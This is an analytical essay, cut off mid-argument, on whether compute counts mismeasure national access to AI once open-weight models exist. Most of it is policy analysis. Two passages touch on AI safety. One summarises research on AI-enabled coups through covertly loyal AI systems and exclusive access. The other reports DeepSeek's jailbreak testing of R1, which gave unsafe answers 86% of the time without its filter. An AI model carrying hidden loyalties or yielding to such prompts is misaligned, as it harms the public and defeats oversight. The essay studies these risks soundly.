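# Do open-weight models make compute a misleading measure of national access to AI?

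## Compute, model weights and national access to AI

National access to AI is the ability of a country's government, companies and residents to use capable AI systems. No direct measure of it exists, so researchers and officials usually estimate it from compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI. They look at a country's compute stock, the AI chips inside its borders or owned by its companies. Two recent examples are an Oxford map of cloud chips and an index of national AI projects by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

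Open-weight models make compute a less certain measure of national access to AI. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own machines, including machines that no national count covers, so a country with almost no registered AI chips may still have a good deal of usable AI. How much depends on the hardware the model needs, how the model compares with the best ones elsewhere, and whether the intended use requires the best model available.

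### Training a model and running it

The model behind a chatbot is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. In training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a unit of text roughly three quarters of an English word long. Later stages of training teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a question, one token at a time, and it does not change the weights. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file, suitable software and enough memory can run the model.

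Training and inference both rely on accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Most are graphics processors (GPUs) for data centres. Training takes far more of them than running one copy of the trained model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes AI supercomputers with tens of thousands of chips, drawing as much power as tens of thousands of American households. It estimates that a single copy of a trained model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. Most AI compute still goes to inference, because popular services run many copies at once.

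The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model through a website or a programming interface. With this hosted access, the model runs on someone else's computers, and the host can limit, monitor or end its use. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. One example is GPT-OSS, discussed in the OECD's *AI openness*, which OpenAI, a company better known for closed models, released in August 2025. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes open-weight from fully open release, because developers usually keep back the training data and the training pipeline. People who download the weights can run the model and alter it by training it a little further on new examples, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch. Tse and colleagues point out that a company can release a closed model's weights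 at any time but cannot recall them afterwards, and can no longer see who runs the copies or for what purpose.

Permission to download a model is no guarantee of being able to run it. The main obstacle is usually memory, and a simple rule gives the minimum:

memory in bytes = total parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 gigabytes. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits, a technique called quantisation, loses some quality but shrinks the model to 4 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop. A model a hundred times larger needs a hundred times the memory, and Tse and colleagues warn that the largest open-weight models still take substantial compute and expertise to serve. These figures exclude working memory, which grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model at once. Many large models use only some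 of their parameters for each token, so their speed depends mainly on the number of these active parameters, while the memory needed to store them depends on the total.

### Why compute became the usual measure

AI development depends on chips, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make chips the easiest of these to govern, and the same properties make chips the easiest to count.

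Large clusters of AI chips are detectable because satellites can photograph the industrial buildings, cooling equipment and power supplies they need. The chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost. They are also quantifiable, since an analyst can count them and look up how many operations each performs per second. Their supply chain is concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

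The paper also scores trained models on these properties. Compute rates high on all four, but a trained model rates low on detectability and quantifiability and medium on excludability. Publishing the weights presumably lowers its excludability further. A measure based on compute therefore counts the part of AI that is easy to detect and leaves out the models people run on it, which are much harder to detect.

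To be a good measure, compute has to track capability as well as be convenient, and for years it tracked capability rather well. The compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010, and performance improved with it fairly predictably. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that models still improve with larger training runs and with more computation before they answer. Because of this link between compute and capability, Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments estimate other states' AI capabilities from what is publicly known about their compute. They add that most large data centres hold general-purpose machines, not AI supercomputers, and that cloud companies rent out most of their capacity. The customers may be in other countries.

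The link between a model's training compute and its abilities has also loosened. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, argued this in October 2025 with policy writers from Google DeepMind. Their main example is the training stage that teaches a model to reason step by step. They estimated that this stage took less than a tenth as much compute for OpenAI's o1 as the initial training of GPT-4o, its probable base model. Yet with that training and more computation per answer, the score on a hard science test rose from 48% to 77%. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, has a similar effect. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI still expects new capabilities to appear first where spending on compute is highest. But when a country downloads its models, the training compute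 is counted in the total of whoever bought it.

### Three meanings of access

People who cite compute figures as evidence of access to AI often do not say which kind of access they mean. A country may be able to build a frontier model, one of the most capable models at a given date. It may be able to run a capable model, whoever built it, at the scale it needs, which could be a few hundred questions a day for a planning staff or many millions for a public service. Or it may be able to keep running that model when a foreign government wants it to stop. Adoption is a separate matter. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, and probably under a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, but a country with a high share of users can still depend entirely on foreign services.

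What a country's compute stock shows about its access to AI depends on whether access means building models, running them, or keeping them running under foreign pressure. A large stock is close to necessary for building, since a country whose developers have no large cluster, at home or rented abroad, will not train a frontier model. A country with the chips may still fail for want of skilled engineers. Compute stock also limits how much a country can run models, but it is weak evidence of whether the country can run a capable model at all, since one copy may fit on a machine that a survey of data centres would miss. As a measure of whether a country could keep a model running under foreign pressure, the total can mislead. A large data centre owned by an American company raises the host country's count, but Americans can still shut it down. Sastry and colleagues list political interference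 among the risks of relying on foreign-owned or foreign-located data centres. A rack of older GPUs running a downloaded model in a ministry basement barely adds to the count, yet a foreign government would have trouble stopping it from a distance. That government could still block replacement chips, and the model would become outdated.

Running models at scale may become harder than obtaining their weights. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers what happens if models reach their best performance by computing for much longer on each question. That would reduce the value of the weights alone and increase the value of the chips needed to run them. If every answer takes 100 times the computation, the same chips can handle only a hundredth of the tasks. This supports using compute stock as a measure, at least for users who need volume. Ord makes an exception for someone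 who wants high performance on a small number of tasks, such as finding information about chemical or biological weapons, because that person can use much more computation on each answer. A small group planning to take over a government may also need high performance on only a few tasks, unlike a national health service.

### Coups and exclusive access

People who forecast coups have a particular reason to care about who has AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that sufficiently advanced AI could let a small group, perhaps even one person, seize power by force or refuse to leave office without the consent of many others. So far, anyone doing this has needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running. Those people can refuse, leak the plan or change sides, and that risk is a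 serious protection against coups. The report argues that AI could do enough of their work to remove the need for their cooperation.

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes several ways AI could enable a coup. A leader might openly deploy AI systems that are personally loyal to them, for instance in the armed forces, or someone inside a developer might build in a loyalty that others cannot detect. The paper also emphasises exclusive access, where a handful of people control systems far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers. Exclusive access deprives everyone else of a defence, because the legislature, the courts and rival parts of the military could use comparable systems to uncover or resist a plot. The paper therefore recommends, among other remedies, that developers share powerful capabilities with several independent parties.

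On this argument, a forecaster should watch the few countries that can build frontier models, and compute stock identifies those countries reasonably well. Open-weight models make exclusive access harder to obtain, since a government and its opponents can download the same file. But they also give a useful tool to a ruler or faction in a country with hardly any compute, a case that the argument from exclusive access was not mainly about. The faction's rivals could get the same models, but it might not need an advantage if it only wants to replace a few thousand clerks and censors who could refuse to cooperate. However, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar have in mind systems well beyond those of early 2025, and replacing soldiers takes machines as well as software.

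### Fixed-threshold and adversarial tasks

Whether a second-best model is good enough depends on the task. In a fixed-threshold task, a certain level of capability is enough, whatever others have. Filtering online posts for forbidden phrases is an example. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, observe that a weak language model in a content filter may already catch most of what it should, so that a stronger one adds little. A censor with a working filter loses nothing when a laboratory abroad releases a better model. (The threshold can move, of course, if people learn to write around the filter.)

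In an adversarial task, such as breaking into a defended computer network, success depends on being at least as capable as the opponent. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noted in July 2026 that the gap between closed and open-weight models gives defenders with the best closed systems time to prepare before similar abilities may become available for download. An attacker who waits for an open-weight model may find that defenders have already repaired the weaknesses it can detect.

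A simple model from Pilz and colleagues shows why time affects these tasks differently. They write the performance *p* of an AI model as a function of the money *i* that its developer invests in training compute, *p* = *f*(*i*). For a given investment, performance rises over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. This rise has an access effect, which lets poorer actors reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets the richest reach higher levels than before. For a fixed-threshold task, the access effect is what matters, and a laggard who crosses the threshold has caught up. In a zero-sum contest, even a small remaining advantage can bring the leader most of the reward.

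The capability of a downloaded model depends on what developers elsewhere choose to release, not on the downloader's own investment. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the lag between open-weight models and the closed frontier at less than a year. In an adversarial task, this lag is very little disadvantage if the opponent has no better model. A faction in a small state, for example, faces its own country's army, opposition and security services, which may have no better model than the faction has, or none at all. The lag is a much greater disadvantage if those opponents can call on an ally or a foreign company to defend them with the best closed model available.

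## The Oxford map of cloud chips and the CNAS index of national projects

Researchers at Oxford and CNAS have both tried to show which countries have their own AI capacity. The Oxford team counted the places where customers can rent AI chips, and CNAS counts government projects. Neither tried to count people who download a model and run it on machines they already have.

### How the Oxford map sorts countries

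*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) maps the locations of AI chips in the public cloud, which is computing capacity that anyone can rent on demand. Providers divide it into cloud regions, each a cluster of connected data centres near a city, and customers must choose a region before renting a machine. In October 2023, the researchers checked the websites and customer interfaces of six large providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China) and recorded which of five Nvidia GPUs each region offered.

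The Oxford researchers found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, but only 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered any of the GPUs studied. China had 27 of those 101 regions and the United States had 22. Together they had almost as many as the other 28 countries, which had 52.

The researchers then sorted countries by the generation of their chips. A country with an A100 (launched in 2020) or an H100 (2023) in at least one region belongs to the Compute North, because developers can train modern models on those chips. A country whose regions offer nothing newer than the V100 (2017) belongs to the Compute South. The V100 may be too slow for training but is still adequate for inference. All other countries make up the Compute Desert. Besides the United States and China, 15 countries fall into the North and 13 into the South. The names allude to the Global North and South, but a few countries don't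 fit that division, such as India in the Compute North and Switzerland in the Compute South.

The census did not record how many chips each region had, so one region with one type of chip is enough to determine a country's category. Providers keep those numbers secret, and none of the ten experts the researchers interviewed could or would supply them. The experts thought American regions probably had more GPUs of any given type, so counting chips would likely widen the American lead. China had more regions, but the United States led in chip quality. Eight American regions offered the H100, no Chinese region did, and the only other region that had it was in the Netherlands.

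*The geography of AI compute* explains that the OECD has since adopted the method for its own indicators, covering nine providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that a 2025 update by the Oxford team found AI chips in 132 of 225 regions. Those regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips for training. Some of the increase may come from the wider set of providers and chips.

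A census of cloud regions can miss much of a country's compute. Finland's one cloud region offered none of the GPUs, so the country belongs to the Compute Desert. Yet Kajaani, Finland, has LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs made by Nvidia's competitor AMD. Lehdonvirta and colleagues mention LUMI as an alternative to the commercial cloud. Russia and Iran are also in the Desert because none of the six providers offers AI chips there, but the census did not cover Russia's own cloud companies, such as Yandex.

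Open-weight models also cause a problem that a more complete census would not fix, because the line between North and South depends on training chips, which matter much less to a country that downloads its models. The larger version of the V100 has 32 gigabytes of memory, twice what an 8-billion-parameter model needs at 16 bits per weight. The OECD currently rates the V100 as good enough for inference and fine-tuning (further training on new examples). The same tier includes the GeForce RTX 3080 Ti, a graphics card for gaming computers, which the OECD counts when a cloud provider rents it out but not when it is in somebody's computer.

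### Epoch AI's country shares

The Oxford map has no quantities, so people who want them usually turn to Epoch AI, which estimated that as of May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France, long strong in scientific supercomputing, had become marginal. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the study by Konstantin Pilz and others that produced these estimates, attributes the shift to private companies, whose share of the total rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

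These shares come from a database of about 500 clusters that, by Epoch AI's estimate, covered only 10–20% of global cluster performance. Epoch AI still believed the distribution was broadly representative, but reporting was uneven across companies, sectors and types of hardware. Epoch AI has since retired the database.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, from October 2026, based on customs records. These records are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, an article for a Taiwanese news site, that the American share of newly acquired compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is about 18% by number of chips but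 10% by computing power, since many of its chips are weaker.

Even for China, the best-studied case after the United States, much of the country's compute is hard to observe. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent in computing power to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. That estimate excludes computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad, a practice US export controls generally permit.

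For a small state, the more serious problem is scale. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's compute, and China has a tenth of the world's, then the world has very roughly 20 million. A server with eight H100s is 0.00004% of that. Adding one would not visibly change any country's share, yet its 640 gigabytes of memory can hold a model of more than a trillion parameters at 4 bits each. National shares are therefore almost useless for judging whether a ministry in Paraguay can run one good model for its own staff.

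### What CNAS counts

CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an online index by Pablo Chavez, Vivek Chilukuri and Ruby Scanlon, lists 184 projects as of June 2026. Sovereign AI usually means a government's efforts to depend less on foreign AI companies. The index deliberately excludes the United States and China. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), which explains the method, a project must have a documented government commitment, material public support and an explicit national purpose, and it must date from December 2022 or later. Where the budget is public, the government must contribute at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data.

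Governments also tend to prioritise compute. Infrastructure, such as data centres, supercomputers and schemes that give researchers computing time, makes up 59% of the projects in the CNAS index, compared with 32% for models and 9% for data. That share is growing. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that infrastructure accounted for 80% of the projects added in the first half of 2026.

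The number of projects is a poor guide to the amount of hardware. Abu Dhabi's government cloud, with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, counts as one project, and so does a shared facility at the University of Cape Town with a grant of about $4.2 million. India has the most projects, 11, but the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment. Some of that investment is only planned, because the published totals combine announcements, contracts and actual spending.

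The index fills some gaps in the Oxford map. Poland's two cloud regions offered no GPUs in 2023, but CNAS lists Helios, a research supercomputer in Kraków that has 440 Nvidia GH200 chips and became operational in 2024.

### National models built on Llama, Mistral and Qwen

The model projects show most directly what open weights have changed. CNAS tracks about 63 of them. About 21 trained a model from scratch, and 25 disclose the existing model they used as a base. Of those 25, 14 used Llama, Meta's open-weight family. At least a dozen other projects neither trained from scratch nor named a base. Llama is therefore the base for more than half of the projects that disclose one, but for only 22% of all the model projects. The real share could be higher, because some projects that don't name a base may also use Llama.

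Adapting a downloaded model takes far less compute than training one. South Korea's A.X K1, a 519-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 GPUs for about 73 days in its initial training alone. Few governments can arrange that. A team that fine-tunes Llama on texts in its own language starts with a model that can already write and reason, so it needs compute only for the fine-tuning.

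Chavez lists many of the adapted models in Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, which uses the index's data to January 2026. Setting them beside the Oxford categories gives this picture:

| Country | National model | Disclosed base | Oxford category, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | ALLaM | Llama | South |
| Indonesia | Sahabat-AI | Llama | South |
| Chile | Latam-GPT | Llama | South |
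| Greece | Krikri | Llama | Desert |
| Bulgaria | BgGPT | Mistral | Desert |
| Poland | PLLuM | Mistral, at least in part | Desert |
| United Arab Emirates | K2-Think | Qwen | Desert |
| Singapore | SEA-LION | Qwen | North |
| Switzerland | Apertus | None (from scratch) | South |
| South Korea | A.X K1 | None (from scratch) | North |

Four countries in the Desert have a national model, and Switzerland trained one from scratch although its cloud regions had only V100s. The comparison is imperfect because most of the models are newer than the census, and several of these countries have bought chips in between. CNAS also does not require model projects to use domestic computers, so a Greek or Bulgarian team could have rented machines abroad. Still, the table shows that a country's place on the map in 2023 was a bad predictor of whether it would soon have its own language model.

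CNAS finds that all the models trained from scratch are far behind the frontier, and that about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. They can still be good enough for a task that requires only a fixed level of performance. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and it did this better than Meta's Llama Scout.

Use of Chinese base models is growing slowly from almost nothing. Before 2025, only one project in the index, in Singapore, used Qwen, the open-weight family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen gained one project per quarter in 2025, with two in Thailand, one in Uganda and one in the Emirates. By January 2026, Consensus Drift counted 5 uses of Qwen among 36 disclosed uses of a base model, against 14 for Llama, 7 for the French company Mistral and 6 for Google's Gemma. (Some projects use several bases.) By the summer, Egypt was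 using Qwen too. CNAS counts Kazakhstan as a sixth country with a Chinese base, but its AlemLLM was reportedly built on a proprietary model with direct help from the Chinese company 01.AI, so it shows Chinese influence but is not really an example of open weights.

Llama's lead looks less secure than its total of 14 projects suggests, because that total did not change between January and June while the number of model projects rose from 50 to about 63. Chavez also notes that Meta has judged its newer Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form, and that Alibaba has hinted at a more closed approach. If both companies stopped publishing weights, governments would have to look elsewhere for newer models. Chavez calculates that Qwen could supply about a quarter of new national models by the end of 2027 if it kept up its 2025 pace, but I would not rely on this figure because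 it is extrapolated from four projects.

National models also spread across borders. Consensus Drift found that 43 of the 50 model projects in the earlier data had released their weights in some open form or had promised to. CNAS lists Krikri under Greece, but a school in Cyprus could download it as easily as one in Athens.

### What the measures miss

The hardware and access that these measures leave out fall into five groups. The table shows how each measure treats them.

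| | Lehdonvirta and colleagues | Epoch AI's chip imports | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government server racks | No | Only within the national total | Only as a qualifying AI project |
| Workstations and gaming computers | No | No, for consumer cards | No |
| Chips inside phones, laptops and other devices | No | No | No |
| Hosted access to machines abroad | Under the host country | Under the host country | No |
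| Weights already downloaded | No | No | Only if a public project adapts them |

A police force that spends $100,000 on a server and runs Qwen unchanged would appear in none of the three as a user of AI. The server is not in a cloud region and is too small to affect a national share, and the force has neither met CNAS's minimum for infrastructure nor adapted the model. The same is true of an army officer running a model on a laptop, or an opposition party running one on a gaming computer.

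Hosted access is missing for a different reason. CNAS deliberately excludes contracts that mainly buy ready-made commercial AI, because they add little to a country's own capability. That makes sense for an index of sovereignty, but it means a country could give every civil servant a subscription to the best closed model and still have no entry. Epoch AI says its separate dataset on who owns the world's AI chips likewise "tracks ownership, not usage".

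The opposite error is also possible, since a foreign company may control a chip inside the country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a study of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, found that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment.

### Whether the measure or the reader is at fault

Lehdonvirta and colleagues made their map to find out which governments can regulate AI through compute. A state can enforce its laws most easily on machines within its borders. A government in the Compute North could demand an audit before it lets anyone train a model in a local cloud region. One in the South could at least control which models companies deploy there, and one in the Desert could do neither. Counting only places where a regulator could intervene is reasonable for this purpose, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues say that they left out private clusters, government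 machines, Google's own chips and the number of GPUs per region. The OECD likewise warns against reading the results as a definitive measure of success.

Readers have often ignored these limits. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* took the 2025 update to mean that more than 150 nations have virtually no access to the compute needed for training. But experts the Oxford team interviewed said the United States leads partly because developers elsewhere can train models in American cloud regions without much loss of performance. If so, developers in a country without the chips may still have access to them, as long as they can pay and the United States allows it.

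Epoch AI's shares have been reused in a similar way. In 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, still cited the May 2025 figures and wrote that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States, although the estimate was of the clusters' performance, not their number. CNAS opens its index by stating that the United States and China have 90% of the computing power needed "to develop and deploy frontier AI". That figure is the sum of Epoch AI's shares for the two countries, which came from a database that covered at most a fifth of the world's cluster performance.

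I think the readers deserve most of the blame, but not all of it. In an interview printed by the NZ Herald, Lehdonvirta compared countries that produce compute with countries that produce oil because they "control access to a critical resource". This is a claim about access, not only about regulation. It is right about training and hosted models, but much weaker for a model that people have already downloaded, because they can keep using it without further deliveries, which they couldn't do with oil.

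Open weights also make the map less useful for its intended purpose. A government in the Compute South can tell the operator of a cloud region not to host a certain model. To stop a resident from running the same model on a private machine, it would first have to find the machine. The map therefore overstates how much a government can control through its cloud regions and understates how many people in the country can use AI.

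## DeepSeek-R1 and models that run on one graphics card

National measures of compute leave out small servers and gaming computers, and how much this matters depends on what those machines can run. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a family of models that included one to suit almost any of them. The largest, DeepSeek-R1, needs a data-centre server, while the smallest is under a gigabyte after quantisation.

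### What DeepSeek released

R1 is a further-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, which the company released in December 2024. R1 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token, which makes it much faster than its size suggests. By the memory rule given earlier, its weights take up 1,342 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 671 at 8 bits and about 336 at 4 bits. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so it can't hold R1 at 8 bits but has plenty of room for it at 4.

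DeepSeek taught the model to reason by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain that the model wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, programming, science or logic. A program checked the final answers, for example by running the code the model had written, and gave each one a reward. The training method then compared each answer with the other 15:

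advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. The model saw no worked solutions during this training, but its answers grew longer and began to include checks and corrections. An early version, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students. The finished R1 had extra training to make its reasoning readable and scored 79.8%, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, then one of the best closed models.

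R1 did not match o1 in everything. On a test of factual recall, R1 got 30% right and o1 got 47%. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek had also trained it mainly on Chinese and English, and it might reason in English when asked a question in another language, which is a drawback for most small states.

A downloaded copy also lacks the safety filter that a hosted service can put around a model, and whoever runs the copy can choose not to add one. When DeepSeek tested R1 with prompts written to get past its refusals, 86% of the answers were unsafe without the company's external filter and 4% with it.

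### How distillation moves capability onto smaller machines

DeepSeek released six smaller models along with R1. They were existing open-weight models, four from the Qwen family and two from Llama, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's answers, a method called distillation.

The teacher writes several answers to each of a large set of questions, including all its working, and the developer keeps only the correct ones. DeepSeek also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and the company added about 200,000 on writing, translation and other general tasks. The 800,000 examples averaged about 5,400 tokens each, or 4.3 billion in total. V3's initial training had used 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 3,000 times as many.

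The student then goes through these examples two or three times. At each point it predicts the next token, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual token more likely. It already learned a good deal of mathematics and programming in its original training, so it mainly has to learn how to work through a problem, check the result and try again. After this training, the student runs without the teacher.

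Training the 32-billion-parameter student model would take roughly nine days on a server with eight H100s, assuming six operations per parameter per token, three passes through the examples, and chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed. A university could manage that, and people who download the finished model don't need to train it.

The table compares R1 and the models distilled from it with GPT-4o, a closed model from May 2024 without this kind of reasoning training. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test. The scores are percentages from Guo and colleagues, and the memory figures cover only the weights.

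| Model | Memory at 4 bits | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 336 GB | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 35 GB | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 16 GB | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 7 GB | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 4 GB | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
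| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 0.75 GB | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student fits on one gaming card, needs about a twentieth of R1's memory, and keeps most of R1's score on all three tests. The smallest student's results show the risk of judging a model by a single test. It easily beats GPT-4o at contest mathematics but does much worse than GPT-4o at programming, and its science score is not far above the 25% that guessing would give.

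Distillation still requires someone to have trained a large model. Guo and colleagues instead trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. It scored 47% on AIME, while a model of the same size trained only to imitate R1 scored 72.6%. Their early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement. A country that uses small models therefore relies on other people's compute, and it has to wait for someone to train a better teacher model before it gets new abilities.

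The teacher does not have to be an open-weight model. DeepSeek found that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and acknowledged that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. The company denied adding such answers on purpose during the final phase of V3's initial training. Keeping a model's weights secret does not entirely stop others from learning from it when its answers are widespread on the web.

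### One gaming card in August 2025

*Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*, published by Epoch AI in August 2025, measured how far open-weight models that could run on a single graphics card were behind the leading closed models. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost under $2,500. The open-weight models had up to about 33 billion parameters. A model that size needs 66 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter and the card has 32, so the largest ones fit only after quantisation, which may slightly reduce their quality.

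The comparison used four measures: GPQA Diamond, the broad knowledge test MMLU-Pro, a combined index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and LMArena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months between a closed model reaching a score and a small open model matching it.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had an LMArena rating of 1,275, and Google's Gemma 2 27B passed it a year later with 1,286. OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index in December 2024, and a Qwen model with 31 billion parameters scored 53 less than eight months later. But the Qwen model still rated below o1 on LMArena, so how long such models take to catch up depends partly on the measure.

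Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, which would make the real lag somewhat longer. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, a model in its data with 4 billion parameters, looks like an example. It scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, slightly more than the 60% of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, but on MMLU-Pro it scored 52% and Claude scored 77%. A ministry that picked Hunyuan-4B for its science score would probably be disappointed with it as a general assistant.

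### Small models in 2026

The models of August 2025 are well out of date. In April 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.6-27B, which it said was better at programming than its previous open-weight flagship, a model with 397 billion parameters. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen3.6-27B* that the new model was a 55.6-gigabyte download and the old one 807 gigabytes. He then tried a 16.8-gigabyte quantised version of the new model, set up to handle one request at a time.

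Its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, came out in August and scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index. As Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, pointed out, that was level with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna at its highest reasoning setting. It was also only one point behind two open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. By November he was running it on a laptop. (Artificial Analysis has made its index harder over time, so the 52 doesn't mean that Qwen3.8-27B is only as good as o1 was.)

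The high score takes extra computation. In a forum thread started by anana_, *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis*, one commenter put the model's token use at about 2.3 times that of GPT-5.6 Luna. This is weak evidence, but it fits what Artificial Analysis (2026) measured for an earlier model, Qwen3.5 27B, which lost five points and used a quarter of the tokens when its step-by-step reasoning was switched off. A user with one card can often wait for a slow answer, but an agency with a million files to read may have to switch the reasoning off and accept the lower score.

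These results suggest that the lag was still under a year, though they don't give a new figure for it. Artificial Analysis found in April that small models with reasoning switched off were matching the scores that frontier reasoning models had reached less than a year before. The small models were still behind the frontier. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, a newsletter report from August, gives a score of 60 for GLM-5.3, a much stronger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI estimates that even the best open-weight models of any size have been about four months behind the closed ones in 2026.

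According to the same report, Alibaba has released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its largest model, which is good news for governments that build on Qwen. The company had been publishing only smaller models and withholding its most capable ones. So far, it has not adopted the more closed approach it hinted at.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues' theory explains why small developers can keep catching up without ever drawing level. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) estimates that hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by a factor of 2.8. These gains multiply, so training becomes about four times more efficient each year.

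Suppose that training a model with some new ability costs $64 million today, which a large company can afford, and that the price falls by three-quarters each year. After three years the price is $1 million, and a university with that budget can train such a model too. A hobbyist with $1,000 has to wait eight years. This spread to smaller budgets is the access effect. But in year three the company's $64 million buys a training run that would have cost about $4 billion at the start. This performance effect keeps the company ahead even though its old model has become cheap to train. If the company also raises its budget every year, as the largest developers have done, its lead in performance can grow.

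One complication is that some tasks have a ceiling, and once the leader is close to it, further efficiency gains mostly help those behind. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Another complication is that the leader may keep its best algorithms secret, so the efficiency gains reach everyone else late.

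In the basic version of the theory, people can use only models they train themselves. Publishing the weights removes that limit. If the company in the example releases its model after one year, the hobbyist gets it seven years sooner and has to pay only for a machine that can run it. Distillation produces a smaller model that can run on a cheaper machine.

### Do small budgets catch up in the end?

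Pilz and colleagues leave open how much the leader's advantage matters. Gundlach and colleagues argue that its advantage over "meek" models, those with a small, fixed budget, eventually shrinks to very little, because each further increase in compute improves a model by less than the one before.

Their argument uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Earlier research had found that loss falls with training compute *C* roughly as follows:

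*L*(*C*) = 1070 × *C*^−0.155 + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. Because the exponent is so small, halving the distance to the floor takes almost 90 times as much compute.

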